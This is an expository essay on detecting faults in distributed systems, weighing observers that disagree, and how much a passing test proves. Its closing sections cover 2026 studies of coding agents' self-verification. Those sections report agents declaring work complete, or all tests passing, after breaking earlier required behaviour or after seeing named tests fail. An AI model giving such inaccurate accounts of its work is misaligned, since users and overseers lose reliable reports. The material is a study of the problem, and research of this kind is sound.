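Engineers can compare a component with others that do the same work, so they don't have to decide in advance how fast it should be. Kaleidoscope, the tool described in *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2019), uses comparison to tell broken components from overloaded ones. It sends test requests along every path through a large storage system once a minute and infers which parts are unhealthy. It then compares their load and errors with those of healthy parts of the same type. Of 843 problems that operators had resolved over two years, Kaleidoscope located 99.3% and identified the likely cause of 95.8%. These figures exclude problems that the operators never noticed.

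Choosing what to compare can be difficult. In an example from Gunawi and colleagues, two machines each collect data from the same two sources, and one source has a slow network card. Both collectors are slow, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. Comparing the two transfers into either collector would expose the slow source.

*SpraySense* (Krebs, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares parallel paths through the networks that connect GPUs. In these networks, each server is attached to a "leaf" switch, and many "spine" switches connect the leaf switches to each other. The sending leaf switch spreads the packets of each transfer over all the spines, which uses the network fully but means that one bad link can affect almost every transfer. Switches count errors and dropped packets, but corrupted switch memory or a failing optical part can cause losses that the counts do not include.

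SpraySense therefore counts the packets that arrive. If a transfer has *N* packets and there are *k* spines, the receiving leaf switch expects about *N*/*k* packets from each. A path that loses a fraction *p* of its packets delivers *pN*/*k* too few. The switch flags a path if its count is below

*N*/*k* − *s*√(*N*/*k*),

where *s* sets the sensitivity. The formula contains a square root because chance variation in the count grows with the square root of the number of packets, whereas the shortfall from a fault grows in direct proportion. Longer transfers therefore expose smaller losses. With 10,000 packets per path, a 1% loss removes 100 packets, and purely random spreading would vary the count by about 100 anyway. With a million packets per path, the loss removes 10,000 and the variation is only about 1,000. Many switches favor the shortest queue instead of choosing at random, which evens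 out the counts. With this method, Krebs and colleagues needed only 20,000 packets per path to detect a 1% loss with no misses or false alarms.

The researchers estimate that in a network with 64 spine switches, SpraySense would detect a 1.5% packet loss on one link within a single training step of Llama 3 70B, a large language model, and a 0.5% loss within five steps. They measured the required packet counts on a test network with eight spine switches and confirmed in simulation that the counts hold for larger networks. In simulation, finding the 0.5% loss with probes took about 31 million extra packets on average, whereas SpraySense adds one small packet per transfer.

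When some links are out of service, competing traffic can make a transfer's packets spread unevenly across parallel paths even without a fault. SpraySense restores the even spread by giving one transfer at a time the highest priority. However, only the network's operator can install SpraySense, and it cannot check a path that carries no traffic. Its comparison of parallel paths also does not work for the link between a server and its leaf switch, because all the server's packets cross that link.

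### What a coding agent may lack

A coding agent often has less access than these detectors. To use callers' evidence about the 20 copies, it would need the load balancer's error records for each copy, or error reports from the programs that use the service. Those may belong to another team or to customers. A test environment without real users may have no such evidence.

Adding hooks or watchdogs requires permission to change the running program. An agent can edit code in its own project, but it cannot instrument an outside service it reaches only over a network. Even in its own project, it would have to deploy the new code and wait for the fault to appear, and the owner might not accept a program that runs 5% slower.

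Comparison is the easiest of the three methods in this example because 19 healthy copies are running beside the broken one. The agent could send the same request to every copy and look for an answer that differs. It would need a way to reach each copy individually, because the load balancer otherwise chooses which copy answers. Comparison would have failed before the agent corrected the configuration, when all 20 copies were wrong in the same way and would have given matching answers. If a service runs as a single copy, the agent can use this method only if it can start a second copy with a configuration it knows to be good.

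## Which observer should be believed when observers disagree?

If 19 copies of a service give one answer and the twentieth gives another, the odd copy is probably broken. But if a correction has reached only one copy so far, the pattern looks the same and only the odd copy is right. An agent that sided with the majority would then undo the correction. To tell the two cases apart, it needs to know how each observer can go wrong.

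### Why a timeout is ambiguous

The simplest disagreement is about whether a process is running. Chandra and Toueg studied this question in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) for asynchronous systems, which have no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. An observer can send a request and wait for a reply, but a working process might take longer than any time limit the observer sets. A longer timeout makes the observer less likely to mistake a slow process for a crashed one, but it also delays the detection of real crashes. In the formal model from *A Model of Actors and Grey Failures* (Bocchi, Lange and colleagues, 2022), a crashed machine, a lost message and a slow link can all cause the same timeout at the receiver.

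In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the processes in an asynchronous system will agree on a value if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg got around this result by giving each process a failure detector that may make mistakes. They described such detectors by their completeness (whether they suspect the processes that have crashed) and their accuracy (whether they avoid suspecting the others).

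| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Eventually, every working process permanently suspects every crashed one | Eventually, at least one working process permanently suspects each crashed one |
| **Accuracy** | No process suspects another before it crashes | There is at least one working process that no other ever suspects |

Accuracy also has "eventual" forms, which allow any number of mistakes up to some point. Neither completeness nor accuracy is useful alone, since a detector that suspects every process forever is complete and one that never suspects anything is accurate. Chandra and Toueg proved that weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy are enough for agreement, as long as a majority of the processes keep working.

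Chandra and Toueg give a way to combine different processes' failure detectors, which may disagree. Each process regularly sends its list of suspects to all the others. A process that receives a list adds those names to its own list and then removes the sender's name. A single report is therefore enough to put a process on the list, where it stays until a message from that process arrives.

This works for crashes because a crashed process sends nothing. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that processes fail only by crashing. In its model, a verdict of "correct" is always true, while "suspect" may only mean that the process is slow. When faults are partial, a report of failure is more reliable than a report of health. The broken copy in the 20-copy example answers every health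 check, which proves only that it has not crashed. A customer's error message is much better evidence about whether it works.

### When observers test one another

An observer can also be faulty. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, modeled a system whose units test one another. A working unit always gives the right verdict on the units it tests, but a faulty unit may pass or fail any unit regardless of that unit's state. The question is whether an engineer who has all the verdicts, and knows that at most *t* units are faulty, can identify every faulty unit.

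Preparata and colleagues proved that two conditions are necessary:

1. There are at least 2*t* + 1 units.
2. At least *t* other units test each unit.

The system needs 2*t* + 1 units because, with only 2*t*, half could be faulty. The working units would pass each other and fail the rest. The faulty units might also pass each other and fail the rest, and then the engineer couldn't tell from the verdicts which half was faulty. Each unit needs *t* testers because a smaller number could all be faulty, leaving the engineer with no reliable verdict on that unit.

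Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that these conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. Otherwise the system must meet a further condition, which *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) states for a system of *n* units: for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* units must together test more than *p* units outside the group. Suppose, for example, that four units all test one another and also test a fifth, which tests nothing. If two of the four are faulty, they can pass each other and fail the two working units, which pass each other and fail the faulty two. The fifth unit also works, but it can't break the tie because it doesn't test the others.

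Now take five units, A to E, with at most two faulty. Each unit tests the next two in alphabetical order, starting again at A after E. Suppose A and B are faulty and give the most misleading verdicts they can:

| Tester | Verdicts | Tester's true state |
|---|---|---|
| A | B passes, C fails | Faulty |
| B | C fails, D fails | Faulty |
| C | D passes, E passes | Working |
| D | E passes, A fails | Working |
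| E | A fails, B fails | Working |

A and B are the faulty units, and an engineer can work this out by starting with E. If E were faulty, then C and D, which both passed it, would be faulty too, making three faulty units when there can be at most two. So E works, and its test results showing that A and B are faulty are correct. That accounts for both faults, so C and D work. An engineer who counted votes would wrongly conclude that C is faulty instead of B, because A and C are the units that fail both of their tests.

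Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, call a set of faulty units allowable if it is consistent with all the verdicts of the units outside it. Of the 16 possible sets of at most two units, only the set of A and B fits this table. Without the limit of two, the faulty units could instead be C, D and E, with A and B reporting correctly. The diagnosis therefore depends on how many observers might be wrong, which an agent rarely knows.

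In this model, a unit's test of itself adds nothing to what the engineer can guarantee. A working unit always passes its own test, but a faulty unit may pass too, so the second condition counts only tests by other units. A failed self-test would show that the unit is faulty, but the engineer cannot count on a faulty unit to fail its own test.

In one way, the model understates how well coding agents can check their own work. A test's outcome depends on the code as well as on what the agent believes, so running the test can expose a typing error. It is much less likely to expose a misunderstanding that also shaped the test.

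The model also assumes that a working observer always gives the right verdict, which makes it too optimistic. The load balancer in the 20-copy example works perfectly and still passes the broken copy.

### Slow observers and false accusations

An observer can sometimes detect its own problems. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, used this idea to improve SWIM, a protocol that machines use to track which members of their group are running. Their company, HashiCorp, makes widely used infrastructure software that relies on SWIM. Each machine regularly pings another member, which means sending it a short message that asks for a reply. If no reply comes, the machine asks several others to ping the same member. If they get no reply either, it tells the group that it suspects the member has failed, and the member has a limited time to refute this.

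An overloaded machine may receive replies and refutations but not process them in time, and so report healthy machines as failed. In a test with 100 virtual machines, overloading just one caused some false alarms. When four were overloaded, healthy machines raised hundreds of false alarms about other healthy machines, because the false suspicions had spread.

With Lifeguard, each machine keeps a score from 0 to 8 that reflects how likely it is to be running slowly. The score goes up by one when a ping fails or when the machine has to refute a suspicion about itself, and down by one when a ping succeeds. Helpers now reply even when the target has not answered them, so a missing reply also adds one, because the fault may be on the machine's own side. The machine multiplies its base time limit of 0.5 seconds by the score plus one, up to a maximum of 4.5 seconds.

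A machine also waits longer before it turns a suspicion into a verdict, unless others confirm it. If *C* other members have raised the same suspicion, the wait is

max(*Min*, *Max* − (*Max* − *Min*) × log(*C* + 1) / log(*K* + 1)),

where *K* is the number of confirmations that reduces the wait to its minimum, normally three. In a group of 128 machines with the most cautious settings that Dadgar and colleagues tried, the wait is about 63 seconds with no confirmation, 37 with one, 21 with two and 11 with three. The first confirmation shortens the wait most. It is also evidence that the accuser is still receiving and processing messages on time.

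Dadgar and colleagues compared plain SWIM with Lifeguard by running 128 members on one large virtual machine and pausing the messages of some of them. Plain SWIM produced 339,002 false alarms across all the runs, and the paused members raised more than 99% of them. Lifeguard reduced the total to 5,193, or 1.5% as many. False alarms raised by healthy members fell from 1,326 to 25. The median time to detect a real failure hardly changed, at about 12.4 seconds, but the slowest 0.1% of detections took at least 21.2 seconds instead of 19.4.

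Lifeguard works because a slow observer can measure its own slowness, but an observer that is fast and wrong shows no such signs. The protocol also treats suspicions from different members as independent, though three machines behind the same failing switch could confirm one another's false suspicions.

### When observers share a mistake

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Engineers had proposed running several independently written programs side by side and taking the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

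Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

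But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases.

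Some inputs are harder than others, and that alone can make programs fail together, even if their programmers never communicated. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and no others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they do so on 0.25%, which is 100 times as many.

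Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem, and that their result did not show that majority voting is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

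The most common fault was again geometric. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points are almost in line. Programs from different agents and in different languages made this mistake. It was avoidable, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests failed any of the million tests that followed.

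Majority voting still helped. Individual programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times, though the worst group failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made and kept those that two of them shared.

The same problem arises when one agent writes both a program and its tests. Suppose a user asks for a time limit of 30 seconds, but the configuration file uses milliseconds. The agent enters "30" and writes a test that checks for 30 in the file. The test passes, and similar tests would too, because they share the same mistake. A second agent that reviews the work against the user's request might also make it. A call to the service that takes five seconds would expose the mistake, because the service would cut it off after 30 milliseconds.

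### Weighing conflicting evidence

Before deciding whom to believe, an agent should ask what each observer could have seen. In the 20-copy example, Kubernetes reports 20 copies ready, the agent's one request succeeds, and a customer reports errors. These observations are compatible because each is correct about a different part of the service.

An agent can be misled if it is wrong about what it is observing. For example, a cache that still holds an old result may answer a request meant for the new version. In the ZooKeeper incident, Panorama's hook appeared to observe a thread but actually observed the queue in front of it. An agent can guard against this by checking the reply for something only the intended component could supply, such as the copy's name and configuration version.

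A report of a specific failure should usually count for more than a general report of success. The claim that a service works covers all its users, so one confirmed error disproves it, even if a thousand requests to other copies of the service succeeded. Panorama's majority rule gives up some sensitivity to such errors to protect against faulty callers.

That protection matters when a caller's own network is broken. If a customer's office has a failing router, its reports of timeouts can be specific, numerous and true even though all 20 copies are working. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) notes that Preparata and colleagues' model assumes that the links between units never fail, so it cannot represent this case. Thulasiraman and Su's *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* describes an algorithm in which a unit accepts a neighbor's reports only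 after testing that neighbor and finding it sound. An agent can do something similar by checking whether the caller can reach other services and whether other callers can reach this one. If so, the fault may be in the path between the caller and the service, as in AWS's database example. The kind of failure also matters, because an error message that names copy 14 shows that the request reached that copy, while a timeout doesn't show how far the request got.

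When the evidence doesn't settle which observer is right, the agent should include the disagreement in its work report as a finding. Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, proposes a similar rule for network links. If an exchange does not complete, the system records the link as "in doubt" instead of declaring it dead, and looks for other evidence. Borrill reports no measurements of the proposal, but the reasoning also applies to an agent. A user learns more from "All 20 copies are ready, but 2 of my 40 requests returned errors" than from "it works" or "it is broken".

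However, reporting every disagreement would produce too many warnings. Observers of a healthy system often disagree for a few seconds, for instance during a restart, because they don't all detect a change at the same time. Repeating the check after a short wait filters out most of these disagreements, but it can also hide an intermittent fault. The agent should therefore keep the first result and mention it if the disagreement is still unexplained.

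Looking for disagreement also fails when all the observers are wrong in the same way, as the 20 copies were before the agent corrected the configuration. Only the user who asked for the correction disagreed with them.

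## How much evidence does a passing check give?

One correct answer is weak evidence that the 20-copy service works. If one copy were broken, the agent's test request would still succeed 95% of the time. Sending more requests helps, and the number needed is easy to calculate if each request hits the fault independently of the others.

### How many requests it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fault makes a fraction *f* of requests fail, independently of one another. One request passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* requests all pass with probability

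(1 − *f*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this probability must be at most 5%, which means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

| Share of requests that fail | Chance that 20 requests all pass | Requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 5 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3/*f*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small. By the same approximation, if *n* requests all pass, the 95% upper bound on *f* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.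 A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain injury cannot rule out a rate of 3%. The approximation fails for a single request, where the exact upper bound is 95%, so the agent's one pass ruled out only failure rates above 95%.

Stricter standards require more tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, it had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure.

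They then asked how long the next test should be if the software fails and engineers repair it. Repeating the original test would ignore the failure, and even unrepaired software would eventually pass if it were tested often enough. Under their rule, software that failed on the 1,000th demand would have to handle another 5,635 without failing, about 1,000 more than the original test required.

A passing check is weak evidence if the agent reran an unreliable test until it passed. If one copy in 20 is broken, a batch of 59 requests has a 4.8% chance of passing completely. An agent that kept sending batches would need about 21 on average to get one that passed. If its work report mentioned only that batch, the evidence would look strong.

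### When 59 passes count as one

Requests are often not independent, because some load balancers choose a copy for each connection instead of each request. According to Kubernetes' *Networking Reference*, the built-in method picks a copy, called a pod, when a client connects, by default at random. Many programs then reuse that connection, including gRPC, a common system for calls between programs. Linkerd's *gRPC Load Balancing on Kubernetes without Tears* (2018) explains that gRPC sends all its requests over one long-lived connection, so they all reach the same pod. Nanda and Cheng (2026) report in *Intelligent Load Balancing in Kubernetes* that this problem still leaves some pods overloaded.

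If the agent sends 59 requests over one connection, there is a 95% chance that they all miss the broken copy, the same as for a single request. If it spreads them over six connections, the chance is 0.95^6, or 74%. The *n* in the formula is therefore the number of times the load balancer picked a copy.

Opening a new connection for each request solves this under the default settings. It doesn't help if the service uses session affinity, which sends every connection from the same client address to the same copy for up to three hours by default. If each reply includes the name of the copy that sent it, the agent can count how many copies it has reached.

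Dependence between requests can also help. If a load balancer assigns requests to the copies in strict rotation and nobody else is using the service, 20 requests will reach each of the 20 copies once.

The choice of input matters in the same way. Suppose all the copies have the new configuration, but the service fails for the 5% of customers whose names contain an accent. If the agent sends the same request for the same test customer 59 times, it has tested one name.

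### Faults that the agent's requests cannot reach

The fraction *f* is the failure rate among requests like the agent's, which may differ from the rate among customers' requests. Suppose the service fails for every customer in one region, which sends 5% of the traffic. The overall failure rate is again 5%. An agent sending requests from another region would never see a failure, however many it sent, but one request from the affected region would reveal the fault.

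In the 2025 incident at Anthropic, the number of requests needed to hit the routing bug depended heavily on the route. At its worst, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, so 18 independent requests would have given a 95% chance of hitting it. On Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's customers use Claude, the rate peaked at 0.18%, so the same chance would have required 1,663 requests. On Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, the rate stayed below 0.0004%, which would have required at least about 750,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a tester could recognize every misrouted request, when the only symptom was a worse answer.

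Another of the three bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so no number of requests through them would have revealed it.

One remedy is to sample each group of users separately. To have a 95% chance of finding a 5% failure rate in any one of 10 regions, the agent would need 59 requests from each, or 590 in total. But it would also have to know that failures vary by region, when they might instead depend on the user's browser, language or type of account. A coding agent will rarely have anything comparable to the reactor owner's simulator, which everyone involved accepted as representative of real demands.

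### From a pass to a probability

Even when requests are independent and representative, a system that passes with 95% confidence can be much less than 95% likely to work. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) illustrate this in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* with 10,000 programs, 200 of which have no faults. All 200 pass a series of tests, and so do 490 (5%) of the 9,800 faulty programs. Although the tests catch 95% of faulty programs, a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being free of faults (200 out of 690).

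The missing quantity is the prior, the probability that the system worked before anyone ran the check. Bayes' rule combines the two. If *P* is the prior, *a* is the probability that the check passes on a working system, and *b* is the probability that it passes on a broken one, then after a pass

P(works | pass) = *Pa* / (*Pa* + (1 − *P*)*b*).

Suppose 70% of an agent's changes work, and its check passes 90% of working changes and 40% of broken ones. A pass then raises the probability that a change works from 70% to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.12), or 84%.

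The rule is easier to apply repeatedly with odds. The prior odds are 7 to 3, and a pass multiplies them by *a*/*b*, here 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A failure divides them by 6, because broken systems fail the check six times as often as working ones (60% against 10%). A failure of this check is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, and would lower the probability that the system works from 70% to 28%.

What a second pass adds depends on how the second check is related to the first:

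| Second check, after a first pass | Factor | Probability that the system works after another pass |
|---|---|---|
| The same deterministic check on an unchanged system | 1 | 84% |
| A check with many of the same blind spots: it passes 80% of the broken systems that passed the first | 1.125 | 86% |
| An independent check of equal quality | 2.25 | 92% |

A deterministic check gives the same result every time on an unchanged system, so after the first pass, a second is certain whether or not the system works and adds no evidence. An agent that ran such a check five times and counted each pass as new evidence would reach 99%, but the right figure is still 84%. The middle row is for observers that share errors, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

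The rule also applies to the 20-copy service. Suppose there is a 70% chance that every copy received the new configuration and a 30% chance that one did not. A working service always passes, and a broken one passes *n* independent requests with probability 0.95^*n*. One pass raises the probability that every copy has the new configuration from 70% to 71%. Twenty passes raise it to 87%, and 59 passes raise it to 98%.

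*b* is hard to estimate in practice. Engineers can insert artificial faults into a program and count how many a check misses, but Bertolino and Strigini don't trust this method for complex software. Artificial faults are usually small changes to single statements, whereas many failures in mature systems have subtler causes, such as two modules written with different assumptions about each other. Experiments that measure how often agents' own checks pass on wrong work are a better guide, and the next section covers them.

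A test an agent writes may itself be wrong. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) describes a code generator that allows for this. It keeps many candidate programs and many generated tests, and estimates how likely each is to be correct. It updates these estimates by Bayes' rule after each test result, and never counts the same result twice. To stop wrong programs and wrong tests from confirming each other, it treats the examples in the problem statement as certain.

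A pass can lower the odds that a program is correct if the test itself is probably invalid. Suppose wrong programs pass 40% of valid tests and 30% of invalid ones, while correct programs pass every valid test and 10% of invalid ones. If a test is 90% likely to be valid, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 2.3. If the test is only 20% likely to be valid, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.875, because wrong programs are more likely to pass it than correct ones are.

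With three language models, BACE scored 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points higher on a set of programming problems than CodeSIM, a leading system that does not generate tests. AgentCoder, which treats all its generated tests as correct, did worse with one of the models than asking that model directly for a solution.

### Why checks along the way are not enough

Choosing where to check can matter more than adding checks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) illustrates this with a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk, A's network software sends it in packets to B's network software, and the program writes it to B's disk. The disk may return bad data, software may copy the data incorrectly, memory may have a brief error, the network may lose or alter packets, and either computer may crash.

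A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these five threats. The designers could instead add protection at every step, but that would require, among other things, that all the software be free of bugs. Saltzer and colleagues propose a check at the end of the transfer. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, is stored with the original. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete. If not, the program tries again. This check catches damage from any of the five causes, as well as from causes nobody has thought of.

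Checks at each stage of a network at M.I.T. gave programmers false assurance. The network verified a checksum every time data passed from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed it was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its memory. The files that went through it included an operating system's source code, and the owners had to correct the damaged files by hand from old printouts.

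The checks along the way are still useful, mainly because they save time. If a network loses 1% of messages and nothing resends them, a file sent as 1,000 messages arrives complete about once in 23,000 attempts (by the same formula, (1 − *f*)^*n*). Resending each lost message makes the transfer practical, but the program still has to check the file at the end.

In the 20-copy example, the agent checks its edit, the rollout command and the pods' readiness. These are all checks along the way, because none tests what a customer receives.

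What counts as the end in an end-to-end check depends on the use. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live phone call with a recorded message. In a call, resending a damaged packet would cause a disruptive delay, and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word instead. For a recording, a short delay is harmless and accuracy matters more. Similarly, for a customer whose page makes 20 requests, the end is the finished page, so testing one request is not a full end-to-end check.

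Even an end-to-end check can miss a fault in a web service, because the agent's test request is only one of those the service will handle. A file transfer program, by contrast, uses a checksum that covers the whole file and repeats the check for every transfer.

### When a local check finds more

An end-to-end check can also miss a fault that later steps hide. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille et al., 2026) analyzes a program with *n* stages, each of which reads one new bit and one bit from the stage before and passes one bit on. A stage has only four possible inputs, so 4*n* local tests are enough to check every stage completely. But an error in an early stage may change the final output for only one of the 2^*n* possible inputs. With 20 stages, finding such an error could take up to about a million end-to-end tests, compared with 80 local tests. This is a deliberately extreme case, and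 most real faults are easier to find from the program's output. The paper also notes that no test of a program's output can reveal some defects, such as correct code that is hard to maintain.

In the 20-copy example, reading all 20 configurations would certainly find the old one, whereas 59 independent requests have only a 95% chance of finding it. But all 20 could match and still contain a mistake, such as the 30-millisecond time limit from the earlier example.

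## How often do coding agents' own checks pass on wrong work?

To apply Bayes' rule to an agent's report, a user needs to know how often the agent's checks pass on broken work (*b* in the previous section's formula). Two studies from 2026 measured this with hidden tests, which the agents could not see or alter. One examined the first check an agent runs on a finished solution, and the other the work it finally submits.

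Hidden tests only approximate what a user wants. They cover only the behavior their writers thought of, so work that passes them may still be wrong, and a badly written test can fail good work. Most of the tasks also involve programs and files in isolated environments, so the studies measure how often agents miss faults in their own work, but not how often they would miss one stale copy among 20 in a live service.

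### The first check on a finished solution

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a command line. Ten models each attempted 89 tasks three times. One task was to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Three language models, acting as judges, found the point in each attempt at which the agent first had a complete solution, and labeled the result of the first checks it ran after that. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests. This let them compare the agents' own checks with the official results for 2,498 solutions.

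| Measure | Definition | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Share of complete solutions that the agent checks | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Error detection rate | Share of wrong solutions in which the check exposes an error | 61% | 49–72% |
| Correct pass rate | Share of correct solutions that pass the check | 90% | 87–93% |
| Error-signal precision | Share of solutions that are wrong when the check exposes an error | 93% | 85–99% |
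| Verification pass reliability | Share of solutions that are correct when the check passes | 52% | 30–67% |
| Repair success rate | Share of detected errors that the agent goes on to fix, so that its final solution is correct | 49% | 24–76% |

A failed check was strong evidence, but a pass was close to a coin flip. Bayes' rule explains why. On average, only 32% of the first solutions were correct. Correct solutions passed the agent's check 90% of the time and wrong ones about 39% of the time, so after a pass the probability that a solution is correct is

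0.32 × 0.90 / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) = 52%.

These pass rates are almost the same as in the previous section's invented example, where a pass raised the probability that the work was correct from 70% to 84%. Here, a solution that passed was less likely to be correct because most of the agents' solutions were wrong.

Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their own errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, detected 70% of its wrong solutions, while GPT-5.5 detected 50%. GPT-5.5 probably avoids most of the obvious mistakes, so the ones it makes are harder to find. A passing check multiplied the odds that the solution was correct by about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.8 for GPT-5.5. Solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were still more likely to be correct (64% against 30%) because 49% of its first solutions were correct, compared with 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

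Agents fixed only about half of the errors they detected. Across the ten models, the repair rate correlated closely with final success (*r* = 0.98). The researchers then trained smaller models on a stronger model's checks and repairs.

By the end of their attempts, the agents had raised the share of correct solutions from 32% to 57%. Roughly three-quarters of this gain came from fixing errors that the first checks exposed. The rest must have come from later work, which the judges did not label. The 52% figure therefore applies to the first round of checks, and an agent's final report on its work may be more reliable.

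The judges counted an error as detected if it was visible in the check's output, even if the agent overlooked it at first, so the 61% detection rate favors the agents. They also counted any successful check as a pass, so the 52% combines checks that test almost everything the user asked for, such as compiling a formal proof, with checks that test very little, such as confirming that a file exists. On 20 attempts with human-reviewed labels, the three judges got all the labels right in 77% to 87% of cases.

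### The last check before submission

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, examined the work that agents submit as complete. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. A language model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, and the researchers hid those tests from the agent. The agent received one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and built on the code it had left after the previous one. It could write and run any tests before submitting. The researchers then ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. They did not tell the agent the result, and they sent the next request whether or not the tests passed.

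Ten models made 55,487 submissions in their first attempts at the chains, and ran tests before 97% of them. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those made after the agent's own tests had passed. By these figures, the agent's tests had passed before about 59% of the wrong submissions and about 61% of the correct ones. A pass at this stage multiplies the odds that the work is correct by only about 1.04, compared with 2.3 for the first check in Luo and colleagues' study.

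The difference arises partly because an agent that finds an error usually tries to fix it and tests again, so its tests have already caught most of the errors they can catch before it submits. The low figure therefore does not show that testing was useless. But a user who reads a work report sees only the final state, and by then "all tests pass" is nearly as common for wrong work as for correct work.

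Agents also tend to overlook mistakes they made earlier. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026), ten agents extended software features over 2 to 10 stages. The agents passed the hidden tests for 63% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. The agents kept the same conversation throughout, so they could look back at their earlier work, but their own tests rarely covered earlier stages. They missed the earlier error in 95% of the stages that followed a failed one.

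Writing more tests may not help much. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about equally often on tasks they solved and tasks they failed. Many of these tests served more to observe the program than to check that its results were correct. Prompting the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the outcome.

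### Why the agents' tests missed the mistakes

The agent often tested the new feature but broke an old one. Of the 1,645 first failures in a chain, 44% broke behavior that had worked before. In 38%, the code passed every hidden test for the new request and broke only earlier behavior, so even a perfect check of the new feature would have passed.

In one example, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three markers that a programmer can put above a function to register it as a command. Request 9 asked for the markers to work together on one function. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older behavior it should preserve. It found that the markers were added in the latest commit, its own work on request 8, and concluded there was nothing to preserve. It rewrote two of them, tested all three together, and reported, "Implementation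 and validation are complete." The two rewritten markers no longer registered a command when used alone, although request 8 had required them to.

In another case, the agent trusted outdated tests. Claude Fable 5 was working on lkml, another Python library, when two of the project's visible tests failed because they expected a colon that an earlier request had removed. The agent put the colon back, which broke two earlier requests, and reported that all 87 tests passed. The benchmark contributed to this mistake because it hid the developers' updated versions of those tests.

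Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 wrong and 300 correct submissions by five models, from earlier runs in which each chain was a single conversation. The agent's last test run had passed before 78% of the wrong submissions and 73% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In at least 43 of the wrong submissions, the agent had already seen a failure in a test that later failed in the hidden check. Its own test output had named the test, and its last mention of that test still reported a failure.

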